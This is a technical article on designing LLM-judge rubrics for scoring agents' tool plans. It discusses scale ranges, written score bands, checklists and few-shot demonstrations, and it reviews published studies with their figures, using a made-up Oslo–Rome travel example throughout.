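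| Moral choices | 0.955 |
| Toxicity | 0.952 |
| Summaries | 0.794 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.726 |

Converting scores from one scale to another works fairly well when the criteria are clear, but badly when the judge has to weigh overall quality. On chatbot answers, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.865 for Gemini but 0.433 for Mistral. The judges ran at a temperature of 1, so some of the disagreement would probably have appeared even if they had scored twice on the same scale.

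A consistent shift, like the one on WritingBench, is easy to correct with a few labelled examples. Changing the numbers on the scale can also change how the scores rank the items, which is harder to correct. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked small models to rate summaries on a five-point scale numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7. The rank correlation of Qwen2.5-14B's scores with human ratings was 0.468 on 1–5 but 0.313 on 2–6. Llama-3.1-8B did best on 3–7. The models seemed to favour particular numbers regardless of the summary, and Llama often gave a 4 on the 2–6 scale. These are old models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the effect may be weaker in current ones.

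A developer who switches from a 0–5 to a 0–10 range should have the judge rescore a sample of old plans instead of doubling their scores. The developer should also refit the pass marks and corrections, and have human raters use the same range as the judge.

### The alternatives

The simplest alternative is a 0–5 scale, which Li and colleagues' results slightly favour. With whole numbers, however, it has no midpoint for a plan that covers exactly half the request, a common case when requests need two tools. Allowing half points solves this but gives eleven levels, the same number as 0–10. The choice then depends only on which labels a particular judge handles better.

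A single yes-or-no verdict on the whole plan is worse for this purpose, because a plan that does half the job must count as a success or a failure. *RECITE* (2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings of revised eligibility criteria with those of ten experts. Kappa was 0.694 on a 0–4 scale and 0.292 for a yes-or-no verdict, but the first figure is a weighted kappa, which exaggerates the gap by giving partial credit for near misses. For tool calls, Verma and colleagues recommend keeping a half mark between 0 and 1. That's sensible, although their evidence comes from the pass–fail conversion that favours judges who give half marks.

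Yes-or-no questions work much better when each one is about something specific. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of how well agents write software specifications, asks its judges whether a response meets each item on a list of criteria. On average, pairs of its nine LLM judgments agreed on 94% of items. On 852 items that two people also checked, a single LLM judgment agreed with a person 89.9% of the time, about as often as the two people agreed with each other (89.6%).

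Coverage and relevance suit this approach because both are fractions. The judge can list what the request needs and mark whether the plan provides each item, then mark whether each call in the plan is necessary. A program can then count the answers and report two scores from 0 to 10. Because the judge doesn't pick the scores itself, any bias it has toward particular numbers doesn't affect them, and a developer can see why a plan lost points.

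A checklist won't necessarily make the scores more accurate. If the judge gets each item right 90% of the time, a plan that covers everything will score 9 on average before rounding, however many items are on the list. That average error of 1 point is only slightly better than GPT-4o's 1.4 in Li and colleagues' study. With only two items, a single mistake also changes the score by 5 points.

The judge's list of needs can vary too. For the earlier request about a flight to Rome and the weather there, a plan that only searches for flights gets a coverage of 5 if the judge lists two needs. If the judge splits the flight into "available flights" and "their prices", the same plan meets two needs out of three and gets a 7. The developer has to either specify in the rubric how finely to divide a request or, for a fixed test set, write the list in advance.

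In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) are cautious about item-by-item marking. They suggest considering it for smaller models or long lists of criteria, and checking that it beats a single rubric. The average errors in RAND's full report on this work range from 9 to 25 percentage points, or 0.9 to 2.5 points on a 0–10 scale, so there is room for improvement with either method. For tool plans, a developer can run both methods on the same 50 to 100 labelled plans and keep whichever comes closer to the human scores.

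## Written score bands

Unless the prompt defines what a 7 means, a judge that scores a plan directly, without a checklist, applies a standard that developers can't inspect. A written score band replaces that standard with an explicit test. For example, the 7–9 band for coverage might be for plans that meet at least two thirds of the request's needs but not all of them. The judge can check whether a plan meets this condition, and a developer who doubts the score can repeat the check.

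### Rating scales for people

Written score bands come from behaviourally anchored rating scales, which the psychologists Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall introduced in 1963 for rating nurses. These scales put examples of specific behaviour next to the numbers instead of labels like "good" and "poor". Head nurses supplied the examples, and other head nurses sorted them by the quality each one illustrated. Smith and Kendall kept only the examples that people sorted and rated consistently, which removed ambiguous wording before anyone used the scale.

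This didn't improve ratings much. In a 1980 review of research on performance ratings, Frank Landy and James Farr concluded that a scale's format makes little difference and called for a moratorium on studies of it.

Researchers now give the same kind of scale to LLM judges. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), GPT-4o uses one to rate transcribed feedback on six criteria. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) describes a behaviour for every score from 1 to 5. For assertiveness, someone who states a view but then leaves things to others gets a 3, and someone who gives reasons and pushes again when opposed gets a 4. Each item also has a list of signals of a high or low score, to help with borderline cases.

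### An example for coverage and relevance

Here is a made-up set of bands for tool plans, with coverage based on needs instead of tool names.

| Score | Coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The plan meets none of the needs. | None of the calls is necessary. |
| 1–3 | It meets at least one need, but no more than a third of them. | At least one call is necessary, but no more than a third are. |
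| 4–6 | It meets more than a third of the needs, but less than two thirds. | More than a third of the calls are necessary, but less than two thirds. |
| 7–9 | It meets at least two thirds of the needs, but not all. | At least two thirds of the calls are necessary, but not all. |
| 10 | It meets every need. | Every call is necessary. |

(Empty plans need a separate rule for relevance.)

These bands agree with the earlier formulas for any plan with fewer than 20 calls and any request with fewer than 20 needs. For the request about a flight from Oslo to Rome and the weather there, they give:

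| Plan | Needs met | Coverage | Necessary calls | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights and weather | 2 of 2 | 10 | 2 of 2 | 10 |
| Flights only | 1 of 2 | 4–6 | 1 of 1 | 10 |
| Flights, weather and hotels | 2 of 2 | 10 | 2 of 3 | 7–9 |
| All four tools | 2 of 2 | 10 | 2 of 4 | 4–6 |
| Hotels only | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 of 1 | 0 |

**Choosing a score within a band.** The flights-only plan can get a 4, 5 or 6 for coverage, and with a pass mark of 5, that choice decides whether it passes. The judge still has to rely on its own sense of the scale, though it now chooses among three numbers instead of eleven. A simple fix is to tell it to use the fraction, which gives a 5. Wider bands make the problem worse. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* gives its judges descriptions for five ranges on a 0–100 scale, such as 61–80, which leaves about 20 numbers to choose from in each.

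**Plans near a boundary.** Under the formula, counting flights and their prices as separate needs raises the flights-only plan's coverage score from 5 to 7. If the judge can choose any score within each band, the same change could raise it from 4 to 9.

A tie-breaking rule can help when a judge can't decide between two bands. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of the values that agents act on, gives its human raters a scoring sheet with instructions to assign the lower defensible score if a case is ambiguous and to record evidence for every score. Its LLM judge matched the human score exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 items, though exact matches are easier on a scale of only 0 to 2.

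The rule should apply only to real ties, because a general instruction to award the lowest defensible score helped deflate marks in Habibullah and colleagues' exam study.

**Vague words** make a score band hard to apply. If the 7–9 band were for plans that "mostly" cover the request, it would be unclear whether covering three needs out of five was enough. "Minor gaps" is also unclear, because the weather might be a minor part of the Rome request for someone going to a meeting but not for someone planning a picnic.

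### The argument for bands

Written score bands should make scores more consistent if judges interpret bare numbers differently and a written description leads them to interpret the numbers the same way.

Different models clearly read the same number differently, as Sunkavalli showed with essay judges. It's less obvious that a single model's reading changes from one call to the next.

Written descriptions of each score evidently don't always override a judge's scoring tendencies. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) gave five judges the same written description of every score from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 still gave more than half of the answers a 5, and Mistral Small gave 4s more often than people did.

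Descriptions also can't settle cases they don't cover. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a mock Thai bar exam. The official rubric has eight bands on a 0–10 scale, based on whether the final answer is correct and how good the reasoning is. Graders pick a band and then a score within it. For instance, a correct answer gets 7–8 if the reasoning is good and 0–1 if it is unusable.

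Three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges scored the same 15 answers. On ten of them, the rubric made the right band fairly clear, and the examiners and the LLM judges were equally consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 for each group.

The other five answers were to a question where candidates could reach the right conclusion without citing the decisive legal provision. The rubric has no rule for scoring answers that do this. Two examiners gave them 6–8, and the third gave them 1–2. The examiners' alpha fell to −0.34 on this question, worse than chance.

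On the contested answers, 22 of the 26 LLM judges gave average scores in or near the majority's range, and none consistently matched the third examiner. So LLM judges can agree with each other even where the rubric has a gap. A developer who tests a rubric only by comparing several LLM judges could easily miss the gap. Having two people score the same plans is a better test.

A rubric for tool plans has a similar gap if it has no rule for wrong arguments, such as Oslo instead of Rome in a weather check.

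The Thai study is small, and nobody graded the answers without the bands, so it doesn't show how much the bands contributed to agreement on the clear cases.

### Is it enough to describe the lowest and highest scores?

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges with and without written criteria. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored answers from BiGGen Bench, which covers nine kinds of task, including reasoning and tool use. The full prompt contained a reference answer and criteria, which included a general statement of what to judge and a description of each score from 1 to 5. Each judge scored every answer five times.

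The table shows how well each judge's average scores correlated with human scores, and how closely its five scores agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha):

| Prompt | GPT-4o, correlation with people | GPT-4o, agreement with itself | Llama, correlation with people | Llama, agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.666 | 0.908 | 0.641 | 0.806 |
| No criteria | 0.591 | 0.909 | 0.555 | 0.807 |
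| No reference answer | 0.638 | 0.921 | 0.581 | 0.824 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.896 | 0.346 | 0.758 |

Removing the criteria made the scores less accurate but no less repeatable. This counts against the argument above, at least if "consistent" means giving the same answer the same score every time. Without criteria, each model still seems to use the numbers in a stable way, but not the way people do.

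The result may depend on the judges writing feedback before they scored. When GPT-4o gave its score straight away, removing the criteria lowered its agreement with itself from 0.912 to 0.818. Criteria also helped a little on EvalBiasBench, which includes answers designed to exploit judges' biases. When the judges wrote feedback first, removing the criteria lowered agreement from 0.865 to 0.839 for GPT-4o and from 0.768 to 0.725 for Llama.

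Removing the criteria also removes the general statement of what to judge, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the score descriptions. In a further experiment, Yamauchi and colleagues kept the general statement and removed only some of the descriptions. Describing just scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation with people's scores, slightly above describing all five, and the judges' agreement with themselves stayed high throughout. The researchers suggest reconsidering whether the middle descriptions are necessary.

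This is a good reason to write the lowest and highest bands first. For coverage and relevance, they're also the easiest to write, since they mean "none" and "all". But this isn't strong evidence for leaving out the middle bands, because correlation is a poor test of whether middle scores are right. Suppose four plans have reference scores of 0, 5, 5 and 10, and a judge without middle bands gives them 0, 7, 7 and 10. The Pearson correlation is 0.96, but with a pass mark of 7, both plans with a reference score of 5 pass.

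A 0–10 scale also has nine scores between its ends, compared with three on a 1–5 scale, and many tool plans belong there.

The evidence from tool calls doesn't settle the question either. Verma and colleagues' detailed prompt, which describes every score, beat a free-form prompt in most comparisons, but the two prompts also differed in other ways.

### What more detailed instructions change

Even if a judge is consistent when it sees the same prompt, small edits to the prompt could change its scores. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tests this with a method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of results. Here, the quality of an answer takes the place of a student's ability, and each version of the judge's prompt takes the place of an exam question. The chance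 that an answer of quality $\theta$ gets a score of at least $k$ with prompt version $p$ is

$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta - \beta_{pk})}}$$

The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of at least $k$. The discrimination $\alpha_p$ is how sharply that chance rises around the threshold. Developers write score bands to try to set the thresholds where they want them. The bands don't necessarily improve discrimination, because describing a boundary does little to help a judge that can't determine which side a plan is on.

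Seven judges scored chatbot replies on five qualities, such as naturalness and coherence. They used an original prompt and three altered copies, which had typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. The researchers then repeated the test with more detailed instructions and reported two measures:

- **Prompt sensitivity** ($C_V$) is based on how much quality varies among replies that get the same score. It measures how much this spread differs between the four versions of the prompt, so lower is better.
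- **Marginal reliability** is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between replies instead of uncertainty in the estimates. Higher is better.

Averaged over the five qualities, the results for six of the judges were:

| Judge | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, detailed | Reliability, original | Reliability, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
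| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Across these judges, average sensitivity fell from 0.23 to 0.16, while average reliability stayed at 0.71. More detail made most of the judges steadier but no better at telling good replies from bad ones.

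This is only indirect evidence about bands, because the detailed prompt doesn't describe individual scores. It defines each quality in several sentences instead of one and includes what should raise or lower the score. The sensitivity measure, $C_V$, also misses some changes a developer would care about. If a typo raised every score by one point, the same replies would still share a score, so $C_V$ would stay the same.

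Both prompts also give conflicting scales for three of the qualities, 1 to 5 in the instructions and 1 to 3 in the output format. This could have made the judges' scores less consistent.

### Order, labels and reference answers

Li, Dou and colleagues tested whether a rubric's layout matters when its content stays the same. They listed the score descriptions from 5 to 1 and in random order, rather than the usual 1 to 5, and also tried replacing the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. In a separate test, they added a reference answer labelled as a 5.

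The judges ran at a temperature of 0 and scored 2,780 answers from BiGGen Bench, along with 2,641 from three other collections. These are the shares of BiGGen Bench scores that changed:

| Judge | 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Full-mark reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
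| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |
| Mistral Small | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |

Most of the changes were small. Reversing the order moved GPT-4o's scores by 0.29 points on average. Some scores might also have changed if the judges had run the same prompt twice. The study doesn't report this, but a temperature of 0 should keep such variation low.

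Changing the order of the score descriptions had little effect on accuracy. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.567 with the usual order, 0.584 with the reverse order and 0.595 with a random one. Listing the descriptions from 5 to 1 slightly improved the correlation for all five judges on BiGGen Bench, but for only three of them on FLASK, the other collection with human scores. The largest gain was 0.03.

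Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unconventional layouts, such as descending order or letters, but the gains seem too small and uneven to rely on. Keeping to one layout matters more, because a seemingly harmless edit can change from a sixth to nearly half of the scores. If the layout has to change, the developer should measure the judge's bias again.

Adding a full-mark reference answer changed the most scores for four of the five judges. It improved the scoring, with some of the highest correlations with human judgment on both collections that had human scores. References labelled 1 to 4 were riskier because DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give scores close to the reference's label.

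For tool plans, the equivalent of a full-mark reference is a correct plan labelled 10, but when Verma and colleagues showed judges the correct plan in a test, the results were mixed.

### How published rubrics word their bands

No published rubric seems to use bands for exactly these two ratings, but three come close. In a study of agent skills, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how well a set of skills covers a task. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) tests methods for working out what a text is about from a language model's internal activity. An LLM judge rates how well each method's list of concepts covers the text. *PersonalPlan* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rates plans for teaching programming, where each step can use a tool and depend on earlier steps.

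| Rubric | Lowest score | Middle score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, coverage (1–5) | Nothing relevant | Some key aspects, but significant parts missing | Every step and aspect |
| Balasubramanian and Feizi, coverage (0–5) | Nothing specific to the text | About half of the important specific concepts (3) | Every important specific concept |
| Wen and colleagues, tool use (1–5) | An invented tool, or at least two unjustified uses | At most one loosely justified use | Every tool exists and fits its step |

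Liu and colleagues' wording is the vaguest. A 4 is for skills that cover "most aspects" with "minor gaps". Skills that cover two steps out of three could score a 3 or a 4, depending on how important the judge thinks the missing step is.

Their prompt also asks the judge to list what the skills cover and what is missing, which makes the score easier to check. But the output format puts the score before the lists. Putting the lists first would probably be better, because the judge would then write out its evidence before picking a number. For tool plans, the judge could write "1 of 2 needs met" before giving the score.

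A lenient judge might give partial credit to a generic concept such as "legal language" because it is accurate for almost any bill in Congress. To prevent this, Balasubramanian and Feizi's rubric gives a list of five generic concepts a 1 for coverage, even if the list broadly fits the subject. A separate rating for the importance of each concept similarly gives a 1 instead of a 3 to concepts that fit the domain but don't identify the topic.

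A tool plan can be generic too. Suppose an agent responds to the Rome request by looking up the user's profile, checking today's date and searching the web for "travel". None of these calls finds a flight or a forecast, so the countable bands give the plan a 0 for coverage, but a judge might not apply them strictly because all three calls look reasonable. A developer could add a line to the rubric that gives general-purpose calls no coverage credit unless they meet a specific need, and test it by scoring some generic plans with and without it.

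Balasubramanian and Feizi also tell the judge not to lower coverage for off-topic extras, because the importance rating already penalises them. A similar instruction for tool plans, that unnecessary calls affect only relevance, might reduce the halo effect.

Wen and colleagues define their bands by counting faults, which makes the bands easy to apply. For the links between steps, a plan gets a 5 if every step uses something from each step it depends on, a 3 if at most one link has no purpose, and a 1 if two or more do. A plan also gets a 1 if its steps depend on each other in a circle or on a step that doesn't exist.

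The rubric leaves scores of 2 and 4 to interpolation, which doesn't really work when a score depends on the number of faults. If a plan with no faults gets a 5 and a plan with one gets a 3, no number of faults corresponds to a 4. Yet a plan enters the dataset only if it scores at least 4 on all five ratings and at least 22 in total, so the pass mark for each rating is a score the rubric doesn't describe.

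Counting faults also ignores the length of the plan. A plan with two unjustified tool uses gets a 1 whether it has 2 calls or 20. The relevance formula would give the 2-call plan a 0 and the 20-call plan a 9.

The wording matters most around the pass mark. If plans need a 7 to run, the developer should draw the line between the 4–6 and 7–9 bands most carefully and include several labelled plans that fall just on either side of it.

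## Few-shot demonstrations and the low-quality example

However precise the bands are, the judge can still go wrong when it splits the request into needs, decides which calls meet them, or turns the counts into a score. For example, the bands don't specify whether "available flights" and "their prices" are one need or two.

A demonstration that includes the steps between a plan and its scores can show the judge how finely to divide a request and what counts as meeting a need. A developer could instead write rules for questions like these, but would have to think of them all in advance. Demonstrations also show the output format, which helps when a program has to read the scores.

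A demonstration covers only one plan, so the judge has to infer which features of that plan earned the score. If the only low-scoring plan is also the longest, the judge might score other plans low just for being long. So it makes sense to use demonstrations alongside bands, not in place of them.

### A poor plan for the Rome trip

The original request, for a flight and a weather forecast, isn't ideal for a low-quality demonstration. With only two needs, it allows no coverage score between 0 and 5. Adding a return flight gives it three needs, and a plan that meets one of them gets a 3. Here is a made-up demonstration, with the tools' schemas shortened to their names:

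```
Request: Find me a flight from Oslo to Rome on 3 May and one
         back on 10 May. Will it rain in Rome on the 3rd?
```

Tools:   search_flights, get_weather, search_hotels,
         convert_currency

Plan:    1. search_flights(from="Oslo", to="Rome", date="3 May")
         2. get_weather(city="Oslo", date="3 May")
         3. search_hotels(city="Rome", check_in="3 May")

Needs:   Flight from Oslo to Rome, 3 May:   met by call 1
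         Flight from Rome to Oslo, 10 May:  not met
         Weather in Rome, 3 May:            not met

(call 2 checks Oslo)

Calls:   1. Necessary
         2. Unnecessary (wrong city)
         3. Unnecessary (the user didn't ask for a hotel)

Coverage:  3   (1 of 3 needs)
Relevance: 3   (1 of 3 calls)
```

Every call in this plan is deliberately related to the trip. A judge would need little help to recognize that a plan that played music was poor, but a judge that scores on overall impression might well give this plan a 6 or 7 because it covers flights, weather and hotels.

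The demonstration also covers two cases that the bands leave open. The outbound and return flights are separate needs, and the right tool with the wrong city gets no credit. The working comes before the scores because the judge will probably copy the layout, and it should count before it picks a number.

A mistake in a demonstration, such as a miscounted need, becomes part of the scoring standard. Two people should score each candidate independently, and the developer should either leave out any plan they disagree on or fix the rubric first. Smith and Kendall screened their nursing examples in much the same way.

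The main reason to include a low-quality plan is that judges tend to overlook faults, as they did in *AgentJudgeBench*. Demonstrations that all score 9 or 10 could have the same effect as an instruction to start from full marks.

### Plans that are poor on only one rating

Suppose the prompt contains the plan above and one perfect plan. Coverage and relevance are then equal in every demonstration, at 3 and 3 or 10 and 10. A judge could reproduce all of these scores by forming a single impression and writing it down twice, which is the halo effect. Two more demonstrations break the link:

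| Request | Plan | Coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights both ways, Rome weather | Outbound flight, Oslo weather, hotels | 3 | 3 |
| Flights both ways, Rome weather | Outbound flight | 3 | 10 |
| Rome weather | Rome weather, flights, hotels | 10 | 3 |
| Flights both ways, Rome weather | Both flights, Rome weather | 10 | 10 |

Across all four, the correlation between coverage and relevance is zero. With only the first and last, it's 1.

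The third plan uses a simpler request because it's hard to make a plan both complete and mostly irrelevant when the request has many needs. A plan that met all three needs of the longer request would have to include at least six unnecessary calls to bring its relevance down to 3.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a set like this reduces halo. A developer could test it by having the judge score other lopsided plans with two demonstrations in the prompt and again with all four, then checking which prompt produces ratings whose gap is closer to the right one.

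### What a single scored example does

The best-known early test of demonstrations in a judge's prompt is in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two chatbot answers was better, then swapped the answers and asked again. Its verdicts were consistent on 65.0% of pairs without demonstrations and 77.5% with three (a win for the first answer, a win for the second and a tie). But they warned that consistent verdicts aren't necessarily accurate and that demonstrations might introduce new biases. The longer prompts also made each call four times as expensive, so they left demonstrations out of their default prompt.

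A more recent paper, *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), compares good and bad examples directly. It uses 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a test for judges, each with one correct answer and three incorrect ones. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 in a separate call. It got a question right only if the correct answer scored higher than the other three, so a tie for first place counted as wrong.

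They then added one scored example to the prompt, made up of another question, an answer to it and a score. In the "high" version the answer was a correct one, and in the "low" version it was a wrong one. They also tried one of each, and an example from a different category of question (the categories include maths, factual accuracy and safety). These are the shares of questions that the judge got right:

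| Example in the prompt | One score per answer | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| High | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Low | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One high, one low | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one score per answer, every kind of example helped a little, and the low one helped most. Lail and Markham suggest that a judge may find it easier to tell an answer from a known bad one than to match it to a known good one. That's plausible, but the low example helped by only 1.4 points more than the high one, or about 24 questions. The margin of error on the baseline is 2.1 points either way, so the difference could easily be chance. It's also odd that showing both examples did worse than showing the low one alone.

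The example from another category did as well as the high-scoring one from the same category. So any benefit probably came from seeing a scored answer, not from learning to judge a particular kind of question.

The low-quality example barely changed accuracy in the two categories closest to coverage and relevance. Accuracy fell from 34.0% to 32.5% in the category that tests whether an answer meets precise constraints in the user's instructions, and rose from 70.1% to 71.5% in the one that tests whether an answer stays on topic. Both changes are well within the margin of error.

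The choice of examples limits what the experiment can show. The judge scored each example itself, once, so the scores contained no information about how people would score the same answers. An example counted as "low" because its answer was wrong, whatever its score, so if GPT-5.4 overlooked the mistake, the "low" example could have had an 8 next to it. The examples also gave only a score, without the working that a full demonstration includes.

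The test also measures whether the judge picks the best of four answers, which depends only on how it ranks them. If an example made the judge score every answer 2 points lower, bringing the scores closer to what people would give, the result wouldn't change. That shift would matter a great deal to a developer who runs plans that score at least 7. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against using demonstrations to get the level of the scores right.

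**Averaging helped much more.** The gain from examples vanished once Lail and Markham averaged eight scores per answer. Averaging just two scores beat any of the examples, and smaller models benefited most:

| Judge | 1 score | 2 scores | 3 scores | 5 scores | 8 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
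| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

Much of this gain may come from breaking ties. With single scores, GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of questions, all of which counted as wrong. Averages can be fractions, so ties fell to 4.5%. If every tie had been between the correct answer and one other, breaking ties at random would have raised the single-score result to about 82% and the eight-score result to about 84%. On that assumption, only about 2 points of the gain came from the judge telling answers apart better. Averaging matters less for a developer who compares each plan with a fixed pass mark, because a tie between two plans is then harmless.

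Temperature had almost no effect on the accuracy of single scores, which stayed between 71% and 73% at every setting from 0 to 1. Averaging eight scores added 9.8 points at a temperature of 1, but only 4.6 at 0. The gain at 0 is slightly surprising because the eight scores should be identical, but in practice they varied. A higher temperature presumably helps because a judge that assigns substantial probability to both 6 and 7 will give some of each, and the average then reflects the balance between them.

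Lail and Markham also tried adding one sentence to the prompt that told the judge what to focus on in that category, such as whether the reasoning in a maths answer is valid. This raised accuracy by 3.0 points with single scores and by 2.1 points with eight. Adding the low-quality example to the same prompt didn't help further. GPT-5.4 went from 83.6% with the sentence alone to 82.6% with both, and the mini model fell from 81.5% to 79.2%, which cancelled the sentence's benefit. A clear criterion was cheaper and more useful than a scored example, at least for picking the best answer, which is a reason to get the bands right before spending time on demonstrations.

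### Do judges learn the scale or the ranking?

A common view is that demonstrations show a judge how to use the scale but don't make it any better at telling good work from bad. In the earlier line, judge score = $a + b$ × reference score + noise, learning the scale would move $a$ towards 0 and $b$ towards 1. Better ranking would reduce the noise for a given $b$.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, a Microsoft study of 42 judges, includes a test of this. Three open models (Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse) scored 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The researchers then added up to three answers with human ratings to the prompt for each language and quality, taking them in turn from the answers that people had rated 0, 1 and 2. The averages for the three models were:

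| | No demonstrations | Up to three |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of scores, as a share of the human spread | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Angle to human scores | 87.7° | 88.3° |

The angle is measured between two sets of scores, each treated as a direction in space. It's 0° if the two sets rise and fall together perfectly and 90° if they're unrelated. For a single quality, the angle is $\arccos |r|$, so it's another way to express the correlation $r$.

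The spread nearly doubled, and the correlation improved from 0.106 to 0.184 for Sarvam-M and from 0.124 to 0.166 for Gemma 3, though it stayed close to zero for Aya Expanse. The angle stayed close to 90°, but this is only weak evidence for the common view. With several qualities at once, the study reports the largest angle between the two sets of directions, which can stay near 90° even when the scores as a whole get closer to people's.

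It's also doubtful that the models learned the scale in any useful sense. The slope $b$ equals the correlation times the relative spread, so the averages imply that it rose from about 0.03 to about 0.08. At a slope of 0.08, an answer people rated 2 scored only about 0.15 points higher than one they rated 0. The models used more of the scale, but nearly all of the extra spread was noise.

The study also split each change in a judge's scores into three parts: a stretch of the original scores, a move towards the human scores, and a remainder. The remainder made up at least 67% of the change for every kind of prompting and training that the researchers tried, so demonstrations did more than stretch the judge's original scores. For demonstrations, the move towards the human scores made up about 1% of the change.

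Another result suggests that demonstrations do more than adjust the scale. The researchers rescaled the scores of judges they had trained on human ratings, to fit people's scores. A trained Sarvam-M judge with three demonstrations in its prompt correlated better with people's scores than the rescaled judges did, however many labelled answers the researchers used for rescaling. The rescaling was also unreliable with fewer than about 40 answers. Rescaling can't change the order of the answers on any one quality, so the demonstrations had presumably improved that order a little. However, the training may have contributed nothing, since untrained Sarvam-M reached the same correlation of 0.184 with demonstrations alone.

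Completeness is the quality closest to coverage, and there the demonstrations made no difference.

**Predicting which exam questions are useful.** *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) gives the common view better support. Chen, Li and colleagues asked models to predict how well each of 793 reading questions separates strong students from weak ones. The questions came from Cambridge English exams at four levels of difficulty. The true value for each question was the correlation between getting it right and doing well on the whole test, already known from real students' results.

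The researchers gave the models four or eight questions with their true values, always from the same exam level as the question to predict but about a different passage:

| Model and number of examples | Rank correlation, all questions | Rank correlation within a level | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.129 | 0.103 | 0.154 |
| GPT-5.5, four | 0.263 | 0.038 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.5, eight | 0.261 | 0.013 | 0.138 |
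| GPT-4.1, none | −0.140 | 0.053 | 0.193 |
| GPT-4.1, four | 0.176 | −0.012 | 0.144 |
| Qwen3-32B, none | −0.043 | 0.025 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-32B, four | 0.231 | 0.010 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3-32B, eight | 0.296 | 0.057 | 0.142 |

(The results for four examples are averages over three different sets. The error is the root mean square.)

The examples reduced the error and improved the overall ranking, but not the ranking within a level. This is probably because they showed the models roughly what value was normal for each level. Questions at the easiest level averaged 0.414, against 0.239 at the hardest, so the models could use the examples to put the levels in the right order without knowing anything more about individual questions.

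Even after the improvement, the lowest error from any model was slightly worse than the error from giving every question the overall average. That would have produced an error of 0.133, the standard deviation of the true values.

For tool plans, the equivalent of an exam level is any obvious group, such as plans for simple requests or plans for complicated ones. If the demonstrations show that plans for complicated requests usually score about 5, a judge could look more accurate on a mixed test set without getting better at comparing two plans for the same kind of request. A developer should therefore check the ranking within each kind of request as well as across the whole set.

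Both studies used tasks where the models could barely rank items even before they saw examples, and the examples seem to have given each item a score without an explanation. Coverage is easier to work out, and a demonstration that lists the needs and checks the calls against them shows the judge a method it can reuse. That might improve the judge's ranking as well as its use of the scale, but neither study tests this.

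### How many demonstrations, and for which judge

Going from no demonstrations to a lot of them gives modest gains. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, tried 0, 5, 10 and 20 examples with three models on classification tasks, where the model has to pick the right label:

| Model | No examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.483 | 0.523 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.412 | 0.443 |
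| GPT-5 nano | 0.487 | 0.515 |

Twenty examples add a lot of text for a gain of 3 or 4 points, particularly when each contains a request, several tool schemas and a plan. The models tested were also small or old, and their task was to pick a label, which is different from scoring quality.

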